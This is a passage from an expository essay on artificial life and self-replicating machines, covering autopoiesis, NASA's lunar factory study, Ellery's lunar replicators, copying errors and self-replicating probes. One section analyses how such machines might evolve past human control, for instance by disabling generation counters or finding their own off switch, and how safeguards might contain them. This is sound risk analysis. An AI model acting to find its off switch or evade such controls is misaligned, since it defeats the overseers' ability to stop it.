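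Too much variation is just as bad, as the American student Fred Stahl found in 1960 when he tried something like Dneprov's experiment on a computer. His world was a ring of 1,350 ten-digit numbers. He wrote a program that crawled along the ring, "ate" the numbers in its path, and copied itself once it had eaten as many as it contained. Copying sometimes introduced errors. The first program produced a second one, which ate its parent's next offspring before it was complete and later killed the parent by eating part of it. The second program was then alone, and it was a mutant that could crawl and eat but not reproduce. Stahl thought he needed a larger world, more programs and a better-chosen mutation rate.

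## A simulated cell that builds its own boundary

Stahl's programs could eat one another because nothing separated the numbers of one program from those of the next. Living cells have a membrane, which they build and repair themselves. In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) simulated a very simple object that does the same. Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana, both Chilean biologists, thought biology concentrated too much on genes, evolution and reproduction, and neglected what makes a living thing a single unit.

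### How the cell forms and repairs itself

The simulated world is a rectangular grid. At the start, one or more positions hold a catalyst and all the others hold substrate, the raw material. The catalyst turns substrate into a third kind of particle, the link. Each time step has four stages:

1. Substrate particles drift into neighbouring holes. They can slip through a chain of bonded links if it is only one link thick.
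2. Free links and catalysts move at random and push substrate out of the way. They cannot pass through a chain.
3. If two adjacent positions beside a catalyst both hold substrate, the catalyst turns the pair into one free link, which leaves a hole. Each catalyst makes at most one link per step.
4. Every link, free or bonded, has the same small chance of decaying back into substrate.

A free link can bond to another link beside it. Each link can have up to two bonds, at least 90 degrees apart, so the links form chains without branches. Bonded links stop moving.

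New links appear next to the catalyst, so chains tend to form around it, and eventually one closes into a ring with the catalyst inside. In *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, Battle shows a run in which the first bonds form at step 3 and the ring closes at step 16, after a badly placed link decays and lets the others bond.

The ring keeps the catalyst in but lets substrate through, so the catalyst can keep making links. The ring also traps these new links, which drift around inside until they reach a gap left by a decayed link and fill it.

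Repair works only if links decay slowly. Varela and colleagues found that the chance of decay had to be below about 1 percent per step, and that a ring needs roughly ten links to have any space inside. At 1 percent, a ring of ten links loses one about every ten steps, while a ring of 50 loses one about every two. Large rings fall apart because a single catalyst makes at most one link per step, whatever the ring's size, and each link has to reach the gap by chance. A robot factory would have the same problem, since doubling its parts would roughly double its breakdowns.

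The published rules were not enough to produce this cell. McMullin (1997) reviewed the algorithm to reprogram it and found significant discrepancies between the published rules and the published results. McMullin and Varela (1997) then discovered from the unpublished code of an early version that the paper had left out a necessary rule, which they call chain-based bond inhibition. Without it, new links inside the ring can bond to one another, and because bonded links cannot move, they never reach the gaps in the ring. The rule inhibits bonding near an existing chain, so spare links stay loose until a gap opens. McMullin and Varela cite the omission as a reason for researchers to publish their complete software.

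The boundary also reduces the number of links, because it keeps some of the substrate away from the catalyst. Battle rebuilt the model with particles that move freely instead of on a grid, and counted the links once a second for 30 minutes. The average was 12.46 with the bonding rule and 17.56 without it, when no ring could form.

Battle argues that the ring also keeps the number of links steady when the supply of substrate changes. The evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a simplified model without any space, in which the number of links, *L*, settled at about 6.6 however much substrate there was at the start. But that figure is what one gets by assuming that substrate enters at a rate of 1/(*L* + 1), regardless of how much is outside. Each link takes two particles of substrate to make, and 1 percent of links decay per unit of time, so the number stops changing when

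1/(*L* + 1) = 2 × 0.01 × *L*, which gives *L* ≈ 6.6.

The amount of substrate outside does not appear in this equation, so it could not have affected the result. With an ordinary membrane, more substrate would enter when more was available outside.

### Self-production without reproduction

Varela and colleagues call a system like this cell autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-producing". They define it as a network of processes that produce components. The components must take part in the network that produced them and make it a distinct unit in the space where it exists. In the model, the links form a ring that separates the cell from the rest of the grid, and the ring helps sustain the reaction that produces the links. If all movement and decay stopped, the same pattern of particles would remain, but Varela and colleagues would then call it a crystal.

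A machine is allopoietic if its operation produces something other than itself. Examples include a car plant and a ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A ribosome contains proteins that ribosomes made, but other processes assemble it.

The paper ends with a six-step test. An observer checks that the system has an identifiable boundary, that it has parts one can describe, and that the properties of those parts explain how it works. Interactions among the boundary's own parts must hold it together, and the system must produce those parts. It must also produce all its other parts, except permanent ones that it needs to make the rest.

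The exception covers the catalyst, which nothing in the model makes. A robot colony that made everything except its microchips could qualify on the same grounds, but only until the chips began to fail. In *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, von Kamp (2002) concludes that the cells in the original model are not autopoietic after all, though those in an extended version are. Von Kamp also finds the concept too ambiguous to define life, and argues that autopoiesis alone does not give a system much autonomy.

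Varela and colleagues deliberately leave reproduction out of the definition. They reason that a unit must exist before it can be reproduced, so being alive cannot depend on reproducing, though they accept that evolution does. They describe reproduction as a unit breaking into pieces that each carry the whole network. The 1974 cell could not do this because it had only one catalyst, so one half would be left without any. It would also have hardly anything to pass on, since all its links are alike. By contrast, von Neumann's automaton can pass on any design but cannot repair itself. Von Kamp's extended cells, which have flexible membranes, do grow and divide.

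### Robot, factory or supply chain

The simulated cell's ring physically encloses it and marks the limit of what it maintains. A robot's casing also encloses it, but does not mark that limit, because the robot did not make the casing and usually cannot mend it. If a robot charges its own battery and replaces its own worn feet, it maintains those processes and little else.

It can be hard to say where self-maintenance stops. Montévil and Mossio (2015) criticise the theory of autopoiesis for not stating explicitly enough what is supposed to be closed, given that organisms constantly exchange matter and energy with their surroundings. If the line is drawn to include the parts that direct a process, such as a furnace, and exclude what only passes through, such as the ore, then the furnace's repair crew would seem to belong inside too.

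Neither of these boundaries determines what counts as one individual under selection. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* separates physiological individuals from evolutionary ones. Bourrat (2024), in *Individuality Through Ecology*, lists discreteness, reproduction and heredity as three properties of a "Darwinian individual".

Even telling one individual from another can be difficult. A strawberry plant sends out runners that take root and become new plants, and the runners break easily. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Philosophy of Biology*, asks whether this is one individual growing or a parent reproducing, and suggests that the answer may depend on the context. Identical twins get two votes in an election, though in some other sense they may be a single unit. Botanists call the separate plants ramets and everything that grew from one seed a genet.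 A thousand robots built from the same design file would be a thousand ramets but one genet. We would count ramets to find out how many robots need batteries, but that count wouldn't establish whether a new design is spreading, because all thousand could come from a single order.

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations distinguishes three kinds of reproducer, which the essay *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* summarises:

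- A simple reproducer can reproduce by its own means and does not consist of smaller things that can do so too. A bacterium is the standard example.
- A collective reproducer has parts that can themselves reproduce, as an animal consists of cells that divide.
- A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus, needs something else to copy it.

Suppose a factory builds walking robots, some of which work in the factory itself. It buys motors and chips from suppliers. It has also built a second factory and given it a copy of all its design files.

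| Candidate | Physical enclosure | Makes its own parts | Has offspring that inherit its differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Its casing | No | Yes, if the factory copies its design |
| Factory | Its walls, if it has any | Some of them | Yes, if each new factory gets its parent's files |
| Supply chain | None | Nearly all, with people's help | No, because there is only one |

The supply chain comes closest to maintaining itself, but it has no offspring and no rivals, so selection can't act on it. The robot is a scaffolded reproducer. The factory is partly scaffolded too, because it doesn't make its own motors and chips. If it did, it would be a simple reproducer, since no robot in it could reproduce alone.

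Selection could act on robots and factories at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Suppose customers love a new robot, but building it wears out the factory's machine tools. Orders would make the design more common within each factory, but factories that built it would have less capacity to build new factories. The design would spread as long as the orders outweighed that loss.

In practice, selection between factories would probably be weak. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. A combination of parts becomes an evolutionary individual only if the whole has offspring that resemble it. Rainey thinks firms might reproduce in this way if their routines, knowledge and training were stored in AI systems that people could copy into new settings.

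Parts can also escape from an individual and start their own lineage. Rainey gives the example of cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. The cancer cells pass from one animal to another and have evolved separately from their hosts. Similarly, a robot design that factories copied from one another might spread through all of them while making each factory less able to build another.

People could keep the lineages apart at first, for instance by forbidding factories to exchange files. Bourrat proposes in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties* that biological groups started in a similar way, with a structure in the environment making them behave like individuals before they evolved the same properties themselves. If a factory later encrypted its own files, it would be keeping its lineage separate without relying on people.

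Two objections would change the table. In *Scaffolded Development*, the philosopher Griesemer (2013) argues that reproduction involves material overlap, meaning that some of the parent's matter becomes part of the offspring. By this standard, the robots and the second factory are not offspring if all their metal is new. Godfrey-Smith objects that the rule does not fit retroviruses, which pass on their sequence without passing on the molecule that carried it. His objection seems right for machines too, because a robot's design matters more to its descendants than where its steel came from.

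The other objection is that Godfrey-Smith requires too much. Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2016) consider biofilms, layers of bacteria in a slime they produce. The slime keeps predators out, captures nutrients and lets the cells exchange signals and genes. Biofilms have their own life cycles and adaptations, but they form when bacteria gather, not when one biofilm buds off another. Ereshefsky and Pedroso think biofilms should still count as individuals. They leave open whether one biofilm inherits from another, though they say traits do pass from earlier biofilms to later ones. A factory that recruited robots from many other factories would be a similar case, and how well it could evolve would depend on how closely its successors resembled it.

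### Markov blankets

Some researchers look for boundaries in statistics instead of in materials or processes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later applied it to living things. Let *I* stand for the states inside a system, *O* for those outside and *B* for a set of states in between. *B* is a Markov blanket if anyone who knows *B* learns nothing more about *I* from *O*:

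P(*I* | *B*, *O*) = P(*I* | *B*).

Suppose the weather affects a robot's battery only by warming or cooling the casing. Once the casing's temperature is known, knowing the weather doesn't help predict the battery's temperature, so the casing's temperature is a Markov blanket. Suppose the model also includes an operator who radios the robot to hurry indoors when it rains, which makes the motors work harder and heats the battery. The weather now has a second way to affect the battery, so the blanket must include the radio signal too. The robot is the same, but the blanket is different because the model includes more variables.

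Critics such as the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg object that a Markov blanket is a boundary in a model, and that Friston's followers treat it as a boundary in the world. The 1974 cell supports them, because its ring is a clear boundary but is not a Markov blanket by itself. Substrate can jump across a link into a hole on the other side without changing the link, so what happens inside also depends on what lies just outside the ring. Markov blankets also occur where there is no individual. If a mine affects an assembly plant only through a smelter's stock of metal, that stock is a blanket between them, but this does not make either the mine or the plant an organism.

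The idea can still help an engineer who wants to protect the robot, because once someone has chosen the variables, it is a matter of fact whether outside influences reach the robot only through its casing and radio. But the equation does not describe copying or inheritance, so it cannot be used to identify a lineage.

### Whether a lineage needs a boundary

The RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes evolved without membranes. A molecule that the enzyme copied faster left more copies, and this advantage didn't spread to the molecules around it. A boundary becomes more important when a machine makes something that its rivals can use.

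Suppose 100 machines share a yard, and one variant spends 1 kilogram of metal a day on running a better furnace that yields an extra 10 kilograms. If all the extra metal goes into a common heap and everyone takes an equal share, each machine gains 0.1 kilograms, but the variant has paid 1 kilogram for it. It ends up worse off than the others, and its line shrinks relative to theirs. If it keeps the metal behind a fence, it gains 9 kilograms. With a leaky fence, where a fraction *f* of the extra metal ends up in the common heap, the variant's daily advantage over each rival is

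10 × (1 − *f*) − 1 kilograms.

This is positive if less than 90 percent leaks out. Selection can favour the better furnace even if the boundary leaks, but the boundary must be tighter when the benefit is smaller relative to its cost.

A wall is only one way to keep what a variant makes within its own lineage. Distance would also work if the variant's neighbours were mostly its own offspring, since they would get most of what leaked. Bolts that fit only one lineage's parts would work too. The modular robots that grow by absorbing loose parts lack this protection because any of them can pick up any module.

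A boundary also gives parts and instructions the protection from damage and theft that Stahl's programs needed. But too much protection can prevent useful sharing. Bacteria in a biofilm benefit from sharing genes, and factories that shared designs could adopt one another's improvements without rediscovering them. The more they shared, though, the less separate their lineages would be.

Energy and materials must be able to cross the boundary, whatever it is made of. In the 1974 model, the rules let substrate through, and the particles move without using energy. Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, criticises much research on the origin of life for treating cells as chemistry in "lipid bags". Even a primitive real cell has to let the right molecules through, cope with water that flows in or out by osmosis, and capture and distribute energy. Modern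 cells regulate their volume, which the earliest ones could not do. A sealed robot factory would have similar difficulties taking in ore and electricity and getting rid of waste and heat.

Some factories might have no outer boundary. *The Next Evolution* mentions the eighteenth-century physician Théophile de Bordeu, who thought of the body as something like a swarm of bees, and suggests that a self-reproducing system could consist of thousands or millions of machines. Together they would make all their parts and collect all their materials, though no single machine could. They could work in the open, spread over several sites, and still be one individual under selection if they reproduced as a group and their plans stayed within the group. Such a factory would be exposed to bad weather and theft, but its deliveries would not have to pass through a gate.

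### Zuse's frame

A boundary separates a replicator from its surroundings but does not show how much it needs from them. Konrad Zuse approached this question through manufacturing. In a 1957 lecture, he described a workshop whose machines could together copy every machine in it. *From Idea to Reality* quotes the question that interested him most: what is the simplest workshop from which a complete industrial plant could "crystallize"? He called this workshop the technical germ-cell. He imagined each germ-cell building a slightly smaller one, until engineers could plant a microscopic germ-cell and supply it with materials and energy while it grew into a factory. He admitted that machines of different sizes would need different manufacturing methods, and left that problem for later research.

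The idea of the frame, which covers everything a replicator needs from outside, comes from Zuse (1967), *Über sich selbst reproduzierende Systeme* ("On Self-Reproducing Systems"). According to *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, the frame also includes the facilities that handle whatever the replicator puts out. Even the simulated cell of 1974 has a large frame, made up of the substrate, the catalyst, the constant free motion and the rules for bonding. A replicator can therefore build its own boundary and still depend on its surroundings for nearly everything else.

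Zuse thought engineers could gradually make replicators more independent by standardising their parts, so that the frame had fewer kinds to supply. A workshop built from 20 kinds of part needs far fewer suppliers than one built from 2,000, even if it contains as many parts.

Zuse began building an assembly machine on these lines, the SRS72, but as far as anyone knows he never got it to work, and he gave up the project in 1974. He had also proposed leaving the control system and its information in the frame. He conceded that one could then question whether the machine was really replicating itself, but he expected this arrangement to be the most practical. It would also make it easier to keep the machines from evolving. Two workshops that took their instructions from the same outside computer might wear differently or work at different speeds, but neither could pass a better design to its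 offspring. Someone would have to change the computer's program, and both workshops would then build the new design.

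## Self-replicating factories on the Moon and probes in space

In the summer of 1980, six years after Zuse gave up his assembly machine, a NASA study team spent ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara in California designing a factory for the Moon that could build more factories. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the results. The Moon has plenty of useful minerals, but workers there would be expensive to support and often in danger, so the team wanted machines to do nearly everything. If the design worked, NASA would have to launch only the first factory.

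### The 1980 lunar factory

The team sketched two designs. In one, each factory builds three complete copies of itself and then switches to making useful goods, so one factory becomes 40 after three generations. In the other, a 100-tonne "seed" lands on the Moon, grows outwards from its edge, and can also build new seeds to start factories elsewhere. The team estimated what the parts of a seed would weigh:

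| Part of the seed | Estimated mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Radio beacons that help robots find their way | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Making parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Roof of solar cells | 22 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. The chemical plant separates the soil into the elements the factory needs. Other machines cast and cut parts from metal and basalt, and robots assemble them. Waste goes back into the inner side of the pit. The paving robots use focused sunlight to melt the ground there into slabs, and the factory expands onto them.

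A seed would take a year to unpack into a disc 120 metres across. It could then make 100 tonnes of machinery a year, enough for a complete copy. The team chose the round figures of 100 tonnes and one year more than it derived them. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could land, and it fell between earlier estimates of 15 and 433 tonnes. The masses in the table are compatible with 100 tonnes only because they are so uncertain. They also leave out the equipment for making microchips, which the team put at 3 tonnes in one place and, according to Freitas and Merkle, at 7 tonnes in another.

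If every factory builds a copy of itself each year, one seed factory becomes 512 after ten years, including the first year of unpacking. Freitas and Gilbreath also describe a faster scheme, in which all the existing factories work together on the next one. Two factories need half a year to build the third, three need a third of a year to build the fourth, and so on. New factories start work sooner, so the population multiplies by about 2.7 a year instead of 2 and reaches 12,367 after ten years. This is an ideal case, because thousands of factories would have to cooperate on a single new one and finish it within an hour. The team also allows two calendar years for each working year in its table, presumably because the factory stops during the two-week lunar night, so ten years of growth would take twenty calendar years.

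### How much the factory could make for itself

The team aimed for a factory that could make all its own parts, including microchips, from lunar soil. To see how hard this would be, they calculated how many kilograms of soil a factory must process for each kilogram of machinery. This amount depends mainly on the rarest element in the design. A factory containing the same 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms. The lunar design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms, which comes to 4,500 tonnes of soil for each new seed.

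Most of that effort goes into the last few percent. In every case the team examined, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90 percent of the material. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore thought it might be cheaper to import the remaining 5 to 10 percent from Earth as vitamin parts, such as ball bearings and precision instruments.

The factory might also depend on Earth for its instructions. Freitas and Merkle point out that the team wanted it to supply all its own materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily its own information. The factory's computer could run everything, people on Earth could operate the machines by remote control, or the computer could do routine work under human supervision. If people on Earth supplied the instructions, the factories would multiply without any inheritance of their own, as Zuse's workshops would have done.

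The team proposed reaching the full design in four phases. A robot would first build a copy of itself from finished parts, then make other products as well, then make its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from raw soil. The first phase included a "fertility test", in which the copy had to build another copy. Forty-six years later, the Columbia team that built robots from magnetic modules had not yet tried such a test.

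### Starting with cruder machines

Even if each factory imports little, total imports become large as the factories multiply. If each seed needed 5 tonnes of parts from Earth, 512 seeds would need about 2,600 tonnes. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes reaching full closure gradually, before there are too many factories.

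Metzger and colleagues would first land 7.7 tonnes of equipment, including excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and three humanoid robots. This is too little equipment to copy itself, so it builds a cruder second generation from poor alloys. These machines are two and a half times as heavy as the first generation for the same work. Metzger and colleagues compare them to machines of the 1700s, but expect later generations to catch up with present technology within a few decades, because engineers on Earth already know how to build it. The third generation makes 90 percent of the electronics for its successors, the fourth 95 percent, the fifth 99 percent and the sixth all of it. People on Earth operate the robots at first, and the robots gradually become autonomous.

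In the model, each generation lasts two years. At full speed, the industry needs 41 tonnes of equipment launched from Earth and grows to 40,000 tonnes of machinery and as many as 100,000 humanoid robots. At half speed, it needs 12 tonnes from Earth but grows to just 156 tonnes and 60 robots. Halving the speed makes the final industry about 250 times smaller because the loss compounds with each generation.

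The results therefore depend on the assumed printing speed. Metzger and colleagues assumed that each printer could produce 0.5 kilograms an hour, when commercial printers managed 0.10 to 0.15. At the commercial rate, a generation might need ten years to build the next. They suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in them, which seems sensible. It is harder to judge their assumption that robots could soon build chip-making machinery as easily as people do. Their estimate leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators.

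Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator" because no generation copies the one before. Engineers redesign the machines each time, and different sites make different parts. Selection can't act on the industry as a whole because there is only one, as with the supply chain in the earlier comparison of robots, factories and suppliers. That would change if the industry reproduced. Their plan reserves material in the fifth generation for six spacecraft, which would carry 72 tonnes of equipment to the asteroid belt to start a second industry there.

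### A factory without microchips

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has tried to simplify the lunar factory so that it needs no chips. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* explains that diggers, pumps, lathes, mills and 3D printers all consist mainly of a frame, electric motors and control electronics. Frames are relatively easy to make, so a machine that could print motors and electronics from lunar materials could build nearly any other machine, including a copy of itself.

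*Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that it is feasible to make vacuum tubes on the Moon, but not transistors. In a vacuum tube, a hot tungsten electrode gives off electrons, which fly to a nickel electrode. A nickel grid between the electrodes controls the flow, so the tube can amplify a signal or act as a switch. Vacuum tubes require only a few materials, but they are bulky. Even a very simple computer chip contains about 2,200 logic gates, and a machine with at least one tube per gate would be enormous.

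Ellery's solution is to print a separate circuit for each task. The circuit is a small neural network, in which each artificial neuron adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and responds when the total is high enough. The program for building these circuits is stored in tiny magnetic rings, one bit per ring. A printer reads the program and prints the circuit. Ellery and Eiben report a circuit of two neurons that steers a small desktop robot around obstacles. They mention a worm with 302 neurons as a possible guide to the minimum size for a whole machine. NASA's team thought its factory would need 272 billion bits of computer memory, so a few hundred neurons seem unlikely to be enough to run one.

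The materials come from a cycle of chemical reactions that recovers most of what it uses:

1. Hydrogen reacts with ilmenite, a common lunar mineral, and produces iron, titanium oxide and water. Splitting the water returns the hydrogen and leaves oxygen.
2. Acid breaks down anorthite, the main mineral of the lunar highlands, into alumina, silica and calcium chloride.
3. An electric current passes through molten calcium chloride and strips the oxygen from alumina or other oxides, which leaves metal.
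4. Nickel-iron meteorites on the Moon supply nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium for magnets, tool steel, vacuum tubes and light sensors.

The cycle needs sodium and chlorine, which Ellery and Eiben consider too scarce on the Moon, so people would have to send ordinary salt from Earth. The machine would therefore fall just short of full material closure.

Ellery's group has made the most progress with the chemistry. *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports a laboratory run that started with imitation highland soil and ended with aluminium wire for a 3D printer. Carleton University also lists papers from 2024 on printed robot parts and a printed magnetron, a vacuum tube that generates microwaves. The group has not yet combined these pieces into a machine that builds another.

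Minnick, LaRocco and colleagues (2025) have come closer with printed parts, though they used ordinary materials on Earth. *3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication* describes a 3D printer that makes motors, electromagnetic actuators and memory of the kinds it needs, whereas earlier self-copying printers made only structural parts. The motor performs about as well as a commercial one. The working memory is mechanical and holds 1,639 bits per gram. At that density, a description of a billion bits would weigh about 610 kilograms, so a printed machine might have to use much of its mass to store its own description.

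### Errors among 1.6 million copies

Ellery (2021), in *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread*, gives the example of a 10-tonne factory that costs $7.5 billion to send to the Moon. Each factory builds two more per generation and keeps working itself, so the population triples every time. With no losses, after 13 generations there are

3¹³ = 1,594,323 factories.

The launch then costs about $4,700 per factory. If each factory made only one copy per generation, there would be 2¹³, or 8,192, factories, and the launch cost would be about $900,000 each. Ellery and Eiben's higher figure of about two million factories comes from a formula that adds the populations of all 13 generations, and so counts surviving machines again in each generation.

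All but the first of these factories get their description by copying. If *R* is the chance of an error in any one bit and *L* is the number of bits, then Ellery and Eiben give the chance of a perfect copy as e^(−*RL*). They say that spacecraft routinely achieve an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, but they would prefer 10⁻¹⁵, to allow for a population of about a million. For a description of a billion bits, the difference is very large:

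| | *R* = 10⁻⁹ | *R* = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors per copy | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Chance of a perfect copy | 37% | 99.9999% |
| Copies with a new error, out of 1,594,322 | about 1,008,000 | about 1.6 |
| Chance that every copy is perfect | practically zero | about 20% |

Later generations also inherit the errors. If altered factories reproduced as well as the others, the higher error rate would leave only about 1,300 of the 1.6 million with the original description. At the lower rate, about 14 on average would carry an error. If the description were long enough to fill the whole memory of NASA's factory, even the lower rate would produce more than 400 new errors.

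Error correction can reduce these rates much further. The simplest method is to store three copies of each bit and use the majority value. If each copy is wrong one time in a billion, two of the three are wrong only about three times in 10¹⁸. The expected number of new errors among all 1.6 million factories then falls to about 0.005. Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies, along with several layers of more efficient codes like those spacecraft use, which add check bits and can repair bursts of errors.

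This calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each copy, but a fault in the circuit that compares the copies could corrupt all of them at once. Error correction also protects only the description, not the machinery that carries it out. A worn printer might make slightly inaccurate printers, just as a bad lathe can pass its fault to the lathes it helps to make. Ellery suggests regularly checking the machines against precise measurements to prevent this.

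### Keeping the factories from evolving

Freitas and Gilbreath describe how selection could work against the factories' owners. If a machine began to spend more time copying itself and less on its other work, and its copies inherited this change, its descendants might soon make up most of the population. Machines that helped their relatives and dismantled unrelated machines could also spread. Others might then imitate the signals that relatives use, and so get repairs or materials they were not entitled to. These behaviors could spread without anyone programming them, as long as the altered instructions behind them left more copies.

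Ellery and Eiben compare four ways to produce machines, depending on where production takes place and whether the copies vary:

| | Central production | Production by the machines themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Ordinary factory | Self-replicators that do not evolve |
| Varying copies | EvoSphere, where robots evolve but people control their manufacture | Self-replicators that evolve |

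Central production would be the surest way to stop runaway copying, because people could close the one factory that makes the machines. But it would also prevent the exponential growth that makes self-replication attractive, so Ellery and Eiben consider it impractical. They choose identical self-replicators with several safeguards instead.

Two of these safeguards involve withholding materials. People on Earth could stop sending salt, or the operators of a central depot at the lunar south pole could stop supplying tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium. Without them, the machines could not make magnets, vacuum tubes or other essential parts. Like the loss of the secret formula in *R.U.R.*, this would prevent new machines from being built but leave the existing ones running.

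The salt supply is probably the weaker of the two controls. According to NASA's figures for soil from the Moon's dark plains, the 4,500 tonnes a seed would dig to make one copy contain about 13 tonnes of sodium and 115 kilograms of chlorine, but only 1.6 kilograms of tungsten. Extracting the chlorine would take a lot of equipment that Ellery's machines would not have. But a shortage would favour any variant that needed less salt, recovered more of it, or took it from other machines. Tungsten would be harder to replace, though machines could still fight over the existing supply, as the factories do in "Autofac". Both controls would also create more work for people as the number of machines grew. If each new machine needed 10 kilograms of salt, 1.6 million would need about 16,000 tonnes.

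Ellery and Eiben would also let the machines receive messages but not send any to one another, and would fix the weights in their neural circuits so that the machines could not learn. But no two printed circuits are quite alike, so each one needs some adjustment after printing, and the equipment for this could also be used to change what the circuit does.

A further safeguard is a counter that stops a line of machines from replicating after a set number of generations, much as human cells can divide only a limited number of times. NASA's team had proposed something similar. Such a counter would fail in any line where an error disabled it, and selection would strongly favour that line because all the others would stop replicating. If an error in any of 100 bits would disable the counter, the expected number of such errors among 1.6 million copies is 0.16 at an error rate of one in a billion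 per bit, but less than one millionth at the rate Ellery and Eiben want. So the counter is useful only if the copying is already very accurate.

Another approach is to keep the instructions out of the machines, as Zuse proposed. Freitas and Merkle discuss a "broadcast architecture", in which machines receive their instructions from outside as they work. They consider the option of running NASA's factory from Earth a partial forerunner. Broadcasting seems the strongest protection against evolution as long as the machines cannot store and reuse what they receive. Freitas and Merkle also regard evolution as safer when it can change only features that the designer has foreseen. Their example is a simulation that could vary a robot's control program, its body size and the number and position of its sensors, but could not invent a new kind of body.

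In case these measures failed, NASA's team suggested building predator machines to take the others apart. It argued that a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population if they worked fast enough, but this is true only if they start early. Suppose a plant builds 100 predators a year, each predator dismantles one machine a day, and the other machines would double in number every year if left alone. The predators can wipe out a population that starts below about 76,000, but a larger one grows faster than they can destroy it.

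The machines might also learn to protect themselves. The team concluded that a machine would need at least four abilities to find and disable its own off switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and changing its own hardware. A factory that repairs itself already needs some of these. Leaving the switch out of the stored description would probably not help, because a machine that could inspect its own body might still find it.

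Ellery and Eiben also discuss letting the machines learn and evolve while people steer them towards useful goals. They doubt this would work, because "partial control is no control" and may be worse than none if it gives people false confidence. The warning about false confidence is reasonable, but equating partial control with no control goes too far. Their own error correction is a partial control, since they accept that some errors will eventually get through. It would still help a great deal if it left people with one or two altered machines to find instead of a million.

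### Probes that copy themselves between the stars

Most of these safeguards depend on Earth being close enough to withhold supplies or send instructions. A probe at another star would have to gather all its own materials and wait years for a reply from Earth. Whether such probes would evolve became part of the debate about extraterrestrial life. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) reviews the main arguments.

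In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that intelligent extraterrestrials do not exist. A civilisation could build one self-replicating probe, which would copy itself at each star it reached without further help from the civilisation. The probes would fill the Galaxy in a time that is short compared with the Galaxy's age, so if anyone had built such a probe, we should expect to find its copies here.

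Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that such probes would be too dangerous to build. By their estimate, as Ellery reports it, the probes would consume the Galaxy within 150 generations, reach a population of about 10⁴⁷, and then attack one another. That number is too high for probes of any useful size, since 10³⁸ probes of 10 tonnes each would weigh about as much as the Galaxy. The probes also could not keep multiplying at a constant rate, because they have to travel to find new material. Freitas and Gilbreath show that once the probes at the edge are spreading as fast as they can travel, the population grows only with the volume they have reached, so doubling the time gives eight times as many probes.

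Neither point removes the danger, because growth limited by travel could still use up one planetary system after another. Ellery replies to Sagan and Newman that biological extinctions prove replication can stop, but extinction has only ended some lineages, while life as a whole has kept copying itself for billions of years. Ellery argues more convincingly that designers could build in error correction and a limit on the number of generations.

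Axel Kowald proposed in 2015 that copying errors would solve the problem by building up over generations until the probes no longer worked. This could explain why nobody has found one on the dwarf planet Ceres. Whether it happens depends on the error rate, as it does for von Neumann's automaton. If every error is fatal and each probe builds two others, the probes die out unless *RL* is less than about 0.69. For a billion bits, *RL* is 1 at one error per billion bits, but one millionth at the rate Ellery and Eiben prefer.

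At that rate, even a very long line of probes would hardly deteriorate. A line that crossed the Galaxy in hops of 10 light-years would make about 10,000 copies in a row, with about a 1 percent chance of even one error. This seems a good answer to Kowald, but a weaker one to the worry that the probes might evolve, because the chance of that depends on the total number of copies. If one probe settled at each of 100 billion stars, about 100,000 of them would have a new error in their description. Even if nearly all of these errors were useless, a single variant that copied itself faster could start a new line.

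Some of these lines might live by taking other probes apart. Ellery cites a 2022 study by Chen, Ni and Ong, which applied the standard equations for predators and prey to self-replicating probes. When prey are common, the predators multiply until they have eaten most of them. Many predators then die out for lack of food, and the prey recover. For small swings, the length of the cycle is roughly

*T* = 2π√(*τ*₁*τ*₂),

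where *τ*₁ is the time the prey take to multiply and *τ*₂ is the corresponding time for the predators. With 500 years for the prey and 2,000 for the predators, a cycle lasts about 6,300 years. The populations rise and fall but never disappear, so Ellery concludes that predators would not explain why we see no probes.

The equations almost guarantee this result, because they allow a population to shrink to a tenth of a probe and then recover. A real population that small would be extinct, at least around that star, until more probes arrived from elsewhere. The model also starts with predators present, so it cannot show how likely predators are to evolve.

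## Breeding physical robots under human control

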